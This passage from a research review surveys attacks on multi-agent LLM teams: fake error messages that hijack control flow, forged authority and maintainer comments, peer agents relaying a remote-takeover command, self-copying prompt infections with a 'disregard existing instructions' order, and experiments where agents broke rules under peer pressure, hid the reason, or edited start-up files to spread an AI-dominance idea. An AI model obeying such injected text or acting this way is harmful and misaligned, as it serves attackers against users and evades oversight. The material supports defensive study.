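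In these frameworks, an agent's refusal is just another message, and the orchestrator decides how to respond to it. None of the five questions in Magentic-One's progress ledger is about whether an action is safe. The closest is whether the team is making progress, and after a refusal the accurate answer is no. The orchestrator may then reword the instruction or choose another agent, just as it would after a broken link. It may choose the ComputerTerminal, which has no model and so cannot refuse.

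Repeated attempts can wear down even a cautious agent. Suppose an agent refuses a dangerous instruction 90% of the time, and the orchestrator tries $m$ times. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one gets through would be

$$1 - 0.9^m$$

That is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 65% for ten. Real attempts are not independent. An agent may be more likely to refuse again if its earlier refusal is still in its history, but it is less likely to refuse if the orchestrator leaves the suspicious part out of its next instruction.

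One of the printed transcripts comes from a file with an older injection text, not the new attack, so it is weak evidence about the false error in particular. But it suggests that a team can override an agent's objection whatever the injected text looked like. Testing each agent separately can show that it refuses harmful requests, but not whether the team respects the refusal.

### A new class of attack, or a variant?

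Triedman and colleagues call hijacking a new class of attack, while Trail of Bits calls it a variant of prompt injection. Jha, who co-wrote the Cornell Tech study, separates the two in the lecture *Hacking AI agents*, covering indirect injection under single-agent attacks and control-flow hijacking under multi-agent attacks. Promptfoo's entry says the attack works through indirect prompt injection. The entry is based on the Cornell Tech paper and doesn't mention an independent check of it.

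The attack in the experiment fits the usual definition of indirect injection, such as the one in *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026). The attachment contains an instruction to run the file, and the team carries it out.

The disguise isn't new to teams either. Trail of Bits includes fake error messages in its list of ways to conceal an injection, along with invisible text and QR codes, and says that attackers can use the same methods against single agents. The formal definition doesn't separate the two cases any better. Take a lone agent $A_1$ that can both read files and run code. Its hijacked trace is

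$$A_1^{\text{plan}} \to A_1^{\text{read}(f')} \to A_1^{\text{run}(f')}$$

Like the team's trace, this has an ordinary beginning, then a reading step, then the attacker's action. NIST already calls a lone agent "hijacked" when it completes the attacker's task.

The stronger argument for a new class is that the agent that reads the hostile text doesn't have to be the one that carries out the harmful action. A lone agent does both, so training it to distrust text in files covers both steps. In a team, the file agent can refuse to run anything and still help the attacker by describing the error. The orchestrator never reads the file, and the code agent receives an instruction from a legitimate superior. The team could therefore fail even if each agent could pass an injection test on its own.

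Trail of Bits' own reconstruction of the attack blurs this distinction. Its web agent delegates to the code agent because the hostile page tells it to, which is ordinary prompt injection with a transfer to another agent as the harmful action. In the file attack, the file agent only has to report what it saw. Both attacks change the control flow, but training the reading agent to ignore instructions in outside content would help more against the web attack than the file attack. Trail of Bits published a video of its demonstration but no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work in another framework but doesn't confirm the Cornell Tech figures.

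Later work by some of the same researchers makes the distinction more important in practice. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control-Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) examined defences that check whether each call to an agent is related to the user's objective and likely to further it. They found attacks that evade these checks, even when advanced models do the checking. A false error is difficult for this kind of defence because running the file looks like a way to finish the user's task.

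"Variant" is the better label for how the attack gets in and for the text it uses. What the Cornell Tech study adds is evidence that a team can fail in a place where tests of its separate agents would not look. How much of the 97% comes from dividing the work is still open. For a given false error $x$, that contribution is

$$\Delta(x) = \text{success rate}_{\text{team}}(x) - \text{success rate}_{\text{lone agent}}(x)$$

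where the lone agent has the same model, file viewer and code runner as the team. If the lone agent also ran the file nearly every time, $\Delta(x)$ would be close to zero and the false error would simply be a good injection text. A large difference would mean that passing the message from one agent to another does much of the attacker's work.

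## False claims of authority and requests from fellow agents

The false error in the Cornell Tech experiment worked without naming anyone. Other attacks depend on who appears to be asking, because the request claims an administrator's approval or arrives from another agent in the team. To measure how much the identity contributes, an experimenter has to make the same request with and without it. For a request $q$, the effect of the identity is

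$$E(q) = \text{success rate}(q \text{ with the identity}) - \text{success rate}(q \text{ without it})$$

Suppose a team carries out 80% of harmful requests that seem to come from an administrator. If it also carries out 80% of the same requests when nobody mentions an administrator, the claim of authority has no effect.

### Claims of authority in the user's prompt

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 300 attacks on agent teams. It covers news, education, finance, healthcare and law, with a team of four agents for each domain. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. There are six kinds of attack, each with ten cases per domain, or 50 in total. The tools are simulated, so the one for posting on a social network returns a confirmation without publishing anything.

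The researchers ran the attacks on ten models, none newer than 2025, in AutoGen's Magentic-One, Round-Robin and Swarm teams. They also ran most of the models in CrewAI.

In the attack that Kavathekar and colleagues call impersonation, the user's prompt claims that someone in authority made or approved the request. In one case, a supposed senior editor authorises the team to skip fact-checking and publish political stories. In another, a doctor from a compliance board wants a patient's diagnostic report to omit an allergic reaction. The attacker lies only about who is behind the request and doesn't forge an agent's name or message.

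The study grades each run on a four-point scale called ARIA (Agent Risk Assessment). For the impersonation cases, the averages over the ten models are:

| Grade | What the team does | Magentic-One | Round-Robin | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses at once | 0% | 8% | 5% |
| 2 | Starts, then refuses | 2% | 6% | 4% |
| 3 | Tries without refusing, but fails | 20% | 6% | 9% |
| 4 | Carries out the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |

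For these cases, a program assigns grade 4 if the log contains the relevant tool call, and GPT-4o sorts the remaining runs into the other grades. The researchers compared the automated grades with human labels on 140 logs across all six attacks. For impersonation, the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels, was 90%.

The grades separate teams that refuse requests from teams that try to carry them out and fail. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite carried out 44% of the impersonation requests in Magentic-One and 40% in Round-Robin. It refused the other 60% in Round-Robin, but in Magentic-One it never refused, and the other 56% were failed attempts. The similar rates don't imply similar safety, because a team that only fails could become dangerous as soon as its agents coordinate better.

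Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the high success rates largely to agents prioritizing instructions from perceived authorities. They assert that well-aligned agents would reject the same requests without a claim of authority, but they report no runs that test this, so the effect of the claim is unmeasured.

The benchmark's other results suggest that the effect could be small. In its direct prompt injections, the attacker adds an order to ignore earlier instructions and use a harmful tool, without appealing to anyone's authority. These attacks succeeded in 82% of cases on average in Magentic-One, 79% in Round-Robin and 68% in Swarm. They involve different requests, so they can't replace the missing comparison, but they show that many of these teams would carry out a harmful order without a claim of authority.

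The wording of the tests may also have raised compliance. One printed AutoGen run, from a direct injection, begins with an instruction to assume reasonable values where information is missing and not to ask the user for clarification. If the impersonation prompts began the same way, they barred the agents from asking for confirmation, which is an obvious precaution. In a printed CrewAI run, the manager agent's reasoning mentions an expected result in which unverified political news goes out. CrewAI tasks include a description of the expected output, so the manager may have learned from the test that the harmful outcome was wanted.

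That CrewAI run also shows how a claim can gain credibility inside a team. The user claims to be the senior editor. The manager, which runs on Qwen3-32B, writes in its reasoning that the stories could spread misinformation during an election, but delegates the job anyway. It writes in the delegation tool's "context" argument that the senior editor has authorised the team to bypass fact-checking. The distribution agent therefore receives the user's unsupported claim as a statement of fact from its own manager.

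Magentic-One's task ledger can have a similar effect. In a printed run with GPT-4o, the orchestrator listed an injected order to corrupt the team's data among the "given or verified" facts, then assigned it to an agent as a step in the plan. The order fit that category because it had been given, even though nobody had verified that the user wanted it.

### Harmful commands from a peer agent

A message from another agent carries an identity even if its text makes no claim about the sender. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, tested whether models would run a harmful command for a fellow agent after resisting it from a user. The command unpacks a program that gives the attacker remote control of the computer. It could arrive in three ways:

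- in the user's prompt;
- in hidden text in a document that the agent looks up;
- from a peer agent, which has read the poisoned document and passes the command to an agent with access to a terminal.

The current version of the study covers 18 models from 2024 and 2025. All 18 ran the command at least once when it came from a peer agent, 17 when it came from a user, and 15 when it came from a document. The researchers tested six prompts for each of these routes, combining three forms of the command with two versions of the message around it, and counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six worked.

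The study's detailed results also show how many of the six prompts led each model to run the command:

| Model | From the user | From a document | From a peer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Magistral Medium | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 5 |
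| Mistral Large | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Small | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Devstral | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (modified) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **All models, out of 108** | **80 (74%)** | **63 (58%)** | **88 (81%)** |

The models flagged the command as malicious in most of the 28 failed attempts from the user, but in a few they neither flagged nor ran it. In 11 of the 80 successful attempts, the model flagged the command and ran it anyway.

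Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models which resist a direct command will run the same command when a peer agent sends it. Of the 28 prompts that failed when the user sent them, 22 worked when they came from a peer. But 14 of the 80 prompts that worked for the user failed when they came from a peer. If the source made no difference and changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 14 would occur about a quarter of the time.

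The increase is concentrated in the four models that were most careful with users: Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they ran the command for 6 of 24 user prompts and 18 of 24 peer prompts. The other 14 models ran it slightly less often for peers, on 70 of 84 prompts compared with 74 of 84 for users. Models picked for low scores on one test tend to score higher on the next, but that alone probably doesn't explain a tripling. This is the study's most worrying result for developers who chose a model because it refuses dangerous requests from users.

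The effect also depended on the message that came with the command. One message replaces some letters with digits and demands that the command be run immediately. It worked in 33 of 54 trials when it came from the user and in 49 when it came through a peer. The other message tells the model to disregard what it knows about a subject and run the command before answering any question about it. This one worked 47 times from the user and 39 times through a peer. A general tendency to trust fellow agents would not by itself produce that reversal.

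The two versions differ in more than the sender. In the user's version, the agent sees the command together with one of these pushy messages. In the peer's version, the first agent reads the message and passes on only the command, so the agent with the terminal sees fewer signs of an attack. The attack can also fail at either agent in the peer's version, because the first may never pass the command on.

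The agents' standing instructions also differ. Both agents are told to work "efficiently and securely", but the one that deals with users is told that requests may contain commands, while the one that deals with peers is told that other agents invoke it to complete specific operations. An agent that runs a peer's command is therefore partly following its developer, who told it to expect such requests. To isolate the effect of the peer's identity, an experimenter would have to send the same bare command under the same instructions and change only the sender.

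An earlier version of the study tested 17 models and found lower rates, with 41% vulnerable to the user's prompt, 53% to the document and 82% to the peer agent. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B resisted the peer's request. That version used only one combination of command and message, which worked through a peer on 15 of 18 models (83%) in the current version. The rise from 82% to 100% therefore comes mainly from trying more prompts. Still, one of the six prompts worked on every model through a peer, and it worked on 16 when it came from a user.

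Whether the attack succeeds also depends on the tool. Lupinacci and colleagues tested three models after replacing the terminal with a tool for checking whether a network address responds. When a user or document supplied an address with the harmful command attached, all three models passed the whole text to the tool, which ran the command. When a peer agent supplied it, they passed only the address and the attack failed. With a different tool, whose options can start other programs, the peer's request again succeeded on all three models.

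### Forged names and forged records

In the peer experiment, the sender's label was accurate because another agent did pass on the command. An attacker can also try to forge the label. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well forgery works on models and single agents, but not on teams.

An agent reads both trusted and untrusted data during its task. In an email, for example, the sender's address is trusted because the mail system supplies it, while the body is untrusted because the sender can write anything there. In ordinary prompt injection, the model mistakes some of the untrusted text for an instruction, whereas in agent data injection it mistakes that text for trusted data.

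Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text. The symbol $\|$ means that one text is embedded in another. An ordinary injection succeeds when

$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

so the model produces almost the same output as if the attacker had written part of the instructions. Agent data injection succeeds when

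$$\text{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \text{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

so the output is almost the same as if the attacker had written part of the trusted record.

The attacker does this by imitating the punctuation that separates one field or message from the next. An ordinary program follows exact rules and treats imitation punctuation inside a message as plain text. A language model has to infer where one item ends and another begins, so the imitation doesn't have to be exact. According to The Hacker News, even curly quotation marks and dollar signs passed for the real separators in the tests.

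One of the attacks forges an author's name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss bugs:

1. A developer asks a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer recommended in a discussion.
2. The attacker has already posted a comment there. Partway through, the text imitates the start of a new comment, with a maintainer's name and role and a command presented as the fix.
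3. The agent's tool returns one comment under the attacker's real name, but the model reads two, the second apparently from the maintainer.
4. The agent proposes the command and explains that the maintainer recommended it. The developer sees this explanation and approves.

The attack worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. Choi and colleagues also found that all three generally refuse to run a command from an untrusted commenter when the developer has asked for the maintainer's fix. Together, these two results come close to the comparison missing from TAMAS, and they are the clearest evidence among these studies that a false identity can change what an agent does. The name matters because the developer's instruction tells the agent to trust one person and ignore the rest.

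Another attack forges a record of the agent's earlier work. A developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it is safe. The attacker's description of the change contains a fake record of the agent fetching the code and finding a harmless version. The agent reviews that version instead of fetching the real code, which is malicious, and recommends merging the change.

The researchers tested the underlying technique on six models, which The Hacker News lists as GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These are more recent than the models in the other two studies, though newer ones have since replaced them. The technique's success rate ranged from 31% to 43% on JSON, a common format for structured data, and from 33% to 100% on web page data.

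Against agents with defences against ordinary injection, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, but agent data injection succeeded up to 50% of the time. The injected data contains no orders for a filter to catch, and the agent keeps working on the user's task, so checking for a change of task doesn't reveal the attack either. The Hacker News reports that adding short random tags to field names lowered the success rate from about 49% to 29%.

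The attacker needs to know how the agent formats its data, which is easy to find out for open-source tools and harder for a commercial service. Woohyuk Choi told The Hacker News that the team had used a series of jailbreak prompts to get GPT, Claude and Gemini models to reveal their formats. He also said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack but had not told the team of any fix. There was no public report of anyone using the attack outside research.

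These results suggest that a separate sender field protects agent teams less well than it appears to. AutoGen's record will still show that the web agent sent the report about the rainfall page. But if the page imitates the start of a message from the orchestrator, the next model may read the report as two messages, the second from the orchestrator. None of these studies tested this on a team, and the boundaries between chat messages may be harder to imitate than those between comments. However, the forged review record imitated the boundaries around tool calls in all three coding agents.

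### When teammates argue and when they change their minds

In an experiment at the security company Check Point, agents were less likely to break a rule when a teammate argued for breaking it, which suggests that agents don't simply trust one another. Laurmaa describes the experiment in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*. It followed an incident in July 2026 when OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of those agents had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it".

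The Check Point team put one agent, running on an unnamed frontier model, in a simulated finance team. Its instructions banned it from opening one folder, but it needed a file from that folder to write its assigned report. To obey the rule, it had to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a shared board with updates from ten teammates, whose messages the researchers had scripted. The researchers adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, then repeated each condition hundreds of times.

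| What the teammates did | Rule-breaking without it | Rule-breaking with it |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban was over and that several of them had read the file | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that obeying cost more than a brief look | 33% | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return an earlier favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate agreed with the rule, then broke it | 33% | 48% |
| Four teammates reversed in this way | 44% | 74% |
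| Eight teammates reversed in this way | 44% | 98% |

The teammates who reversed first posted that they would obey the rule, and later that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do anything. Laurmaa suggests that a change of mind signals new information, whereas a teammate who pushes for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as applying pressure.

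Rule-breaking fell to 11% with the insistent teammates, even though they also claimed to have read the file, so that claim alone doesn't explain the increase. The earlier agreement, the change of mind or the lack of pressure must also matter. The published results don't separate these factors, because they don't include teammates who quietly break the rule from the start.

In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never mentioned a teammate's influence. It gave no explanation in about 90% of them, and in the rest it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted. That message was evidently on the board in at least some of the reversal runs, so the agent had an excuse as well as an example to follow. The message doesn't explain the rise from 44% to 98%, because Laurmaa reports that the runs were identical apart from the reversal. But the reversals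 might have less effect without such an excuse.

The size of the effect is also uncertain outside this scenario, because an agent that starts out undecided is easier to sway in either direction than one that nearly always obeys. The two baselines differ by 11 points, which makes the 15-point increase from a single reversal less convincing than the results for four and eight. The account comes from an engineer at Check Point, which sells security products for AI agents. Still, the large, steady increase with the number of reversals is hard to dismiss as noise.

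### What would reconcile the results

A difference in roles could explain much of the apparent conflict. In the experiment by Lupinacci and colleagues, the agent with the terminal exists to carry out other agents' requests. The finance agent's teammates aren't in a position to direct it, and their requests contradict a rule in its instructions. If so, the finance agent should comply more often with an orchestrator than with a teammate, and the agent with the terminal should refuse more often if its instructions forbid unknown programs.

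Visible persuasion may also make an agent more suspicious. The peer's bare command, the forged maintainer's name and the teammates' reversals contain no argument for the agent to reject. Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a corrupted agent that used only persuasive language on its teammates, and the attack failed in every domain, model and arrangement. This result, from a different group using older models, is consistent with Laurmaa's finding.

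But one very pushy message, which told models to disregard their knowledge, succeeded in 87% of trials when it came from the user. Models may tolerate pressure from a user that they would resist from a fellow agent, because users outrank agents. The finance agent's model may also be better at recognising pressure than the models of 2024 and 2025. Laurmaa doesn't name that model, so we can't tell from the published figures whether the difference is due to the model or the sender.

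An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the model and the harmful request the same and varying four things:

- the sender: the user, the orchestrator or a teammate;
- the claim of authority: none, one stated in the text or one forged in the sender's label;
- the rule: an explicit ban or only a general instruction to work securely;
- the other teammates: silent, obedient, breaking the rule from the start or reversing.

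Testing all the combinations would take $3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 72$ conditions, or 7,200 runs at 100 per condition. Measuring the term in $E(q)$ that TAMAS is missing would take only 1,500 runs, with its 50 impersonation requests repeated without the claim of authority on the same ten models and three AutoGen teams.

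## Compromised agents whose messages spread through the team

An attacker who already controls an agent doesn't have to forge its name. If a corrupted web agent sends the orchestrator false rainfall figures, the sender field and any digital signature are genuine. Chu adds that such an attack can spread from agent to agent without access to the channels between them, since each compromised agent relays the attacker's text in its normal messages.

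*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), which is about add-on packages that agents can install, describes how agents trust the channel they receive each other's messages through. Current frameworks have no standard trust model to limit this trust. A malicious add-on installed by one agent can therefore affect an orchestrator that has much wider permissions and never installed the add-on.

Some hijackings don't spread. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which another agent adopts the attacker's content or practice, from control-flow hijacking, in which an orchestrator calls an unsafe agent or function. The false error on the rainfall page leads the code agent to run one program, but the agent's later messages are normal. If the attack had spread, those messages would also carry the attacker's instruction.

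### An instruction that asks to be copied

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, described an instruction that spreads through a team much as a virus spreads between computers. It has four parts:

- an order to disregard the agent's existing instructions;
- a payload, which gives each agent a job that suits its role and tools;
- a data section, where agents add information as the text passes through;
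- an order to copy the whole text into the agent's own output.

Suppose the rainfall page contains such an instruction, and the attacker wants the user's calendar. The web agent repeats the instruction in its report. The orchestrator, which has access to the calendar, adds the entries to the data section and includes the text in its next assignment. The code agent can reach the internet, so it sends the data to the attacker. The web agent had no access to the calendar, and the code agent received the entries only through the orchestrator.

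The copying matters most when agents see only part of the conversation. In a group chat, the code agent can read the web agent's report, so the instruction may need to appear only once. If each agent receives only the previous agent's message, the instruction disappears as soon as one agent leaves it out. Lee and Tiwari tested both arrangements with models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o, and found teams highly susceptible even when the agents did not share all their messages. They also simulated a town of agents, where the infection spread through conversations.

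A long chain is still an obstacle. If each agent passes on a working copy with probability $c$, independently of the others, the instruction survives $h$ hand-offs with probability

$$c^h$$

For three hand-offs, that is 73% if $c$ is 0.9, but only 13% if $c$ is 0.5. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to improve on existing infections. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, an undated progress report, says their attack worked in very shallow systems but did worse in systems with two or more layers. Agents in between often diluted or removed the infection. The pipelines included agents that summarise text, and a good summary leaves out text irrelevant to the task.

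Shared memory can get an attack past this obstacle, because other agents can read a stored passage without anyone repeating it in a message. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how a poisoned entry in one agent's private memory can enter the shared memory and influence an agent that never saw the original attack. The payload can also be simple. An attack called CORBA, summarised in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), uses harmless-looking instructions to keep agents sending one another useless messages until the team can no longer work.

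Repairing the first compromised agent may not be enough once others have picked up its malicious instruction. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes attack agents, which are malicious from the start, from infected agents, which were benign until a message misled them. It describes a case in which the team still collapsed after the attack agents were detected and repaired. Clean-up is harder if the agents belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an organisation cannot see or control how another organisation's compromised agent infects its own agents.

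### A benchmark with one malicious agent

*ACIARENA* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for attacks in which one compromised agent exploits the trust of the others. Each of its 1,356 test cases pairs one of 28 attacks with an ordinary task from mathematics, programming, science or medicine. A language model selected tasks that were complex and easy to divide, because a compromised agent might make no difference to a task that a single agent can solve alone.

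The attacker can enter at three points:

| Attack surface | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial input | The instructions, memory or tool descriptions that an agent receives |
| Malicious agent | The profile that sets out an agent's role |
| Message poison | A message on its way from one agent to the next |

The first of these covers tool descriptions as well as outside content. The owner of the rainfall page can show text to the web agent but normally cannot rewrite the descriptions of the agent's tools.

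At each point, the attacker has one of three goals: hijacking, disruption (stopping the team from completing its task), or exfiltration (getting the team to reveal something confidential, such as an access key for a paid service).

An and colleagues refined the attacks automatically. They wrote down a goal, had a program produce variants of the attack, ran each variant on several teams, and kept the one with the best score. For a variant $a'$ tested on $N$ teams, the score is

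$$J(a') = \text{stealth}(a') + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{harm}_j(a')$$

Stealth measures how closely the text resembles a normal input, profile or message. Harm measures how well the teams' responses match the attacker's goal, averaged over all the teams, so the search favours attacks that work on most of them. A team with a low attack success rate has therefore resisted general-purpose attacks, but an attack written for that team might still succeed.

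The benchmark scores only the team's final response. For 771 cases, a program searches the response for a particular string. For the other 585, all of them disruption attacks, GPT-4o decides whether the attack succeeded. In a check on 50 tasks, its verdict matched the majority of three human annotators 98% of the time.

In one printed hijacking attack, the malicious agent tells the other agents that limits in their environment make the programming task impossible, and urges them to submit a different function that reports an error to an outside server. The attack counts as a success if the string search finds the server's address in the final response, even if nobody runs the function. A response that quoted the address only to warn the user about it would also count. In the Cornell Tech experiment with the false error, by contrast, an attack succeeded only if the attacker's code ran.

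### How often the attacks worked

The six teams differ in size and in how they reach an answer. The AutoGen team has only an assistant and a user proxy, so the results do not cover AutoGen's group chat or Magentic-One. MetaGPT has five agents. CAMEL has a user agent and an assistant that converse with each other, a critic, and an agent that specifies the task. AgentVerse has a solver, an evaluator, a critic, and an agent that assigns roles. In Self Consistency, five agents answer separately and a sixth combines their answers. In LLM Debate, three agents argue before a fourth combines the results.

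An and colleagues tested MetaGPT only on programming tasks. On those tasks, with GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, the results were:

| Team | Tasks solved without an attack | Hijacking succeeded | Disruption succeeded | Exfiltration succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14% | 20% | 59% | 26% |
| AgentVerse | 58% | 48% | 46% | 80% |
| AutoGen pair | 51% | 81% | 91% | 78% |
| Self Consistency | 53% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
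| MetaGPT | 51% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| LLM Debate | 54% | 100% | 87% | 80% |

The hijacking rates were mostly much lower outside programming, where LLM Debate, for example, ranged from 17% to 25%.

A team can be hijacked and still give a correct answer. LLM Debate included the attacker's content in every hijacking run on programming tasks, but also solved the user's task in 34% of them. Self Consistency was hijacked in 95% of runs and solved the task in 44%. These figures add up to 139%, so at least 39% of its runs did both.

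Exfiltration succeeds at almost the same rate in five of the six teams, probably because most of the attacks in this group work on nearly every team and a few work on almost none. The rates would likely vary more if each team had its own chance of resisting each attack. The 80% rate may therefore depend mainly on which attacks the researchers included.

The published margins of error also don't show how often the attacks would succeed on a fresh set of programming tasks. The researchers ran each experiment three times, with the models set to vary their wording as little as possible. The zero margin for MetaGPT's 100% means only that the three runs agreed.

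The best entry point depended on the attacker's goal. Changing an agent's input usually worked best for hijacking and exfiltration, while corrupting its profile was often better for disruption. Poisoned messages were the least predictable. They almost always succeeded at disruption in some tests and almost never at exfiltration, so altering one agent's messages is not simply a weaker form of controlling the agent.

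### CAMEL's low rates

CAMEL looks like the safest team by a wide margin, but it also fails at most of its ordinary work:

| Domain | Tasks CAMEL solved without an attack | Hijacking succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 7% |
| Programming | 14% | 20% |
| Science | 16% | 0.6% |
| Medicine | 7% | 0% |

An and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to this low utility. Similarly, some teams in TAMAS tried to carry out harmful requests and failed. On programming tasks, CAMEL was hijacked more often than it solved tasks under normal conditions.

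The figures for science and medicine suggest a more basic problem. The questions come from GPQA and MedMCQA, two multiple-choice datasets with four options per question. If the benchmark kept the options, guessing would score about 25%, well above CAMEL's 16% and 7%. The team may often have ended its conversation without stating an answer that the program could recognise. Its accuracy on science questions rose to 23% during the hijacking attacks. A result near zero from such a team is weak evidence about whether its agents would resist a malicious fellow agent.

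CAMEL did much worse in an earlier experiment. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, put the attacker on the channel, with control over the messages that reach one agent and nothing else. The attacker's own language model works in a loop:

1. It intercepts the messages on their way to the chosen agent.
2. It compares them with its previous instructions and judges how close the team is to the attacker's goal.
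3. It writes a new instruction that suits the agent's role.
4. The agent follows the instruction and sends its reply to the others under its own name.

With GPT-4o running all the agents, these attacks succeeded in 49% to 99% of cases in teams built with CAMEL, and in 41% to 97% in teams built with AutoGen. The lower rates came from attempts to change the answer to a multiple-choice question. Attempts to slip an extra function into a program had success rates of at least 73%. The function has a reassuring name but lists the files in the user's folders. He et al. suggest that other agents accept it because it doesn't interfere with the program they asked for, which would also help explain the hijacked but correct answers in LLM Debate and Self Consistency.

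The two studies used different models, tasks and arrangements of agents, and the attacker in the study by He could adjust its text during the conversation. The studies don't show which of these differences made CAMEL vulnerable, but they do show that a team isn't safe just because it was built with CAMEL.

### Weighting success by distance

A corrupted agent that writes the final answer needs no help from its colleagues. One at the start of a chain has to get its content past all of them. An and colleagues take this into account with a Propagation Vulnerability Index. Let $L_i$ be the shortest distance from agent $i$ to the final response, and let $\text{ASR}_i$ be the attack success rate when agent $i$ is the malicious one. The index is

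$$\text{PVI} = \sum_i \frac{L_i}{\sum_j L_j}\,\text{ASR}_i$$

Agents further from the final response count for more. Suppose a web agent passes its findings to a code agent, which passes its result to a writer, and the writer answers the user. The distances are 3 for the web agent, 2 for the code agent and 1 for the writer. If attacks succeed 90% of the time through the writer, 60% through the code agent and 30% through the web agent, the index is

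$$\frac{1 \times 90\% + 2 \times 60\% + 3 \times 30\%}{1 + 2 + 3} = \frac{300\%}{6} = 50\%$$

The plain average of the three rates is 60%. The index is lower because attacks weaken on the way to the user. Swapping the rates for the writer and the web agent would leave the average at 60% but raise the index to 70%.

An and colleagues read a higher index as a stronger tendency for attacks to propagate, but the index also rises with the team's general weakness. If every agent in a team gives the attacker an 80% chance, the index is 80%, even though distance makes no difference. Subtracting the plain average removes the effect of general weakness. The result is $-10$ points in the worked example, $+10$ after the swap and zero for the uniform team.

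The index also scores only the final response, as the benchmark does. If the web agent got the code agent to run a harmful program but the writer then produced a clean answer, the index would not count the attack.

### Newer models and longer chains

An and colleagues did not test models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 because of the cost. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used more recent models to study whether one agent could spread an idea through a team by messaging the other agents.

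Six agents worked on a shared programming project for 30 turns each. One had a system prompt that gave it an ideology and a drive to spread it, and it could only send private messages. At the end, the agents wrote notes in a memory file for their own future use. A language model scored the notes from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its notes scored 3, meaning that they clearly advocated the ideology.

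The harmful idea that AI systems should dominate humans took hold in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not in teams running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Benign ideas, such as a devotion to whales, generally spread more easily. In some of the Gemini teams, agents dropped their assigned work and changed a start-up file so the idea would persist. In one of 20 trials, they also queried the cloud service they were running on.

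Spread fell sharply when the first agent could message only one colleague, who then had to convince the rest. To study longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and then wiped their conversations, so that an idea could survive only in the files an agent had written. If an infected agent converts each new contact with probability $p$, the number of infected agents tends to grow when each of them meets more than

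$$\frac{1}{p}$$

others. At $p = 20\%$, that is more than five.

Some ideas lasted ten hops almost unchanged, while others kept spreading but lost their content. One began as a claim that agents depend on American technology and ended as a remark about their processor type and operating system. The search that generated the prompts also produced orders to copy the text word for word, which guard against this drift and are much like the fourth part of Lee and Tiwari's instruction.

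Drift would be a bigger problem for a hijacker than for someone spreading an ideology. An idea can still spread in a vague form, but a program with a missing line may not run, and a changed web address sends stolen data to the wrong place. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", partly because a brief warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread.

### Attacks in two halves

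An attacker can also avoid sending any recognisably malicious message. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) introduces conjunctive prompt attacks, in which the attacker splits a harmful instruction into two parts that look innocent separately. One part is a short trigger in the user's request. The other is hidden in the standing instructions of one agent, perhaps one supplied by an outside company. The attack works only if the team sends the part of the request containing the trigger to that agent.

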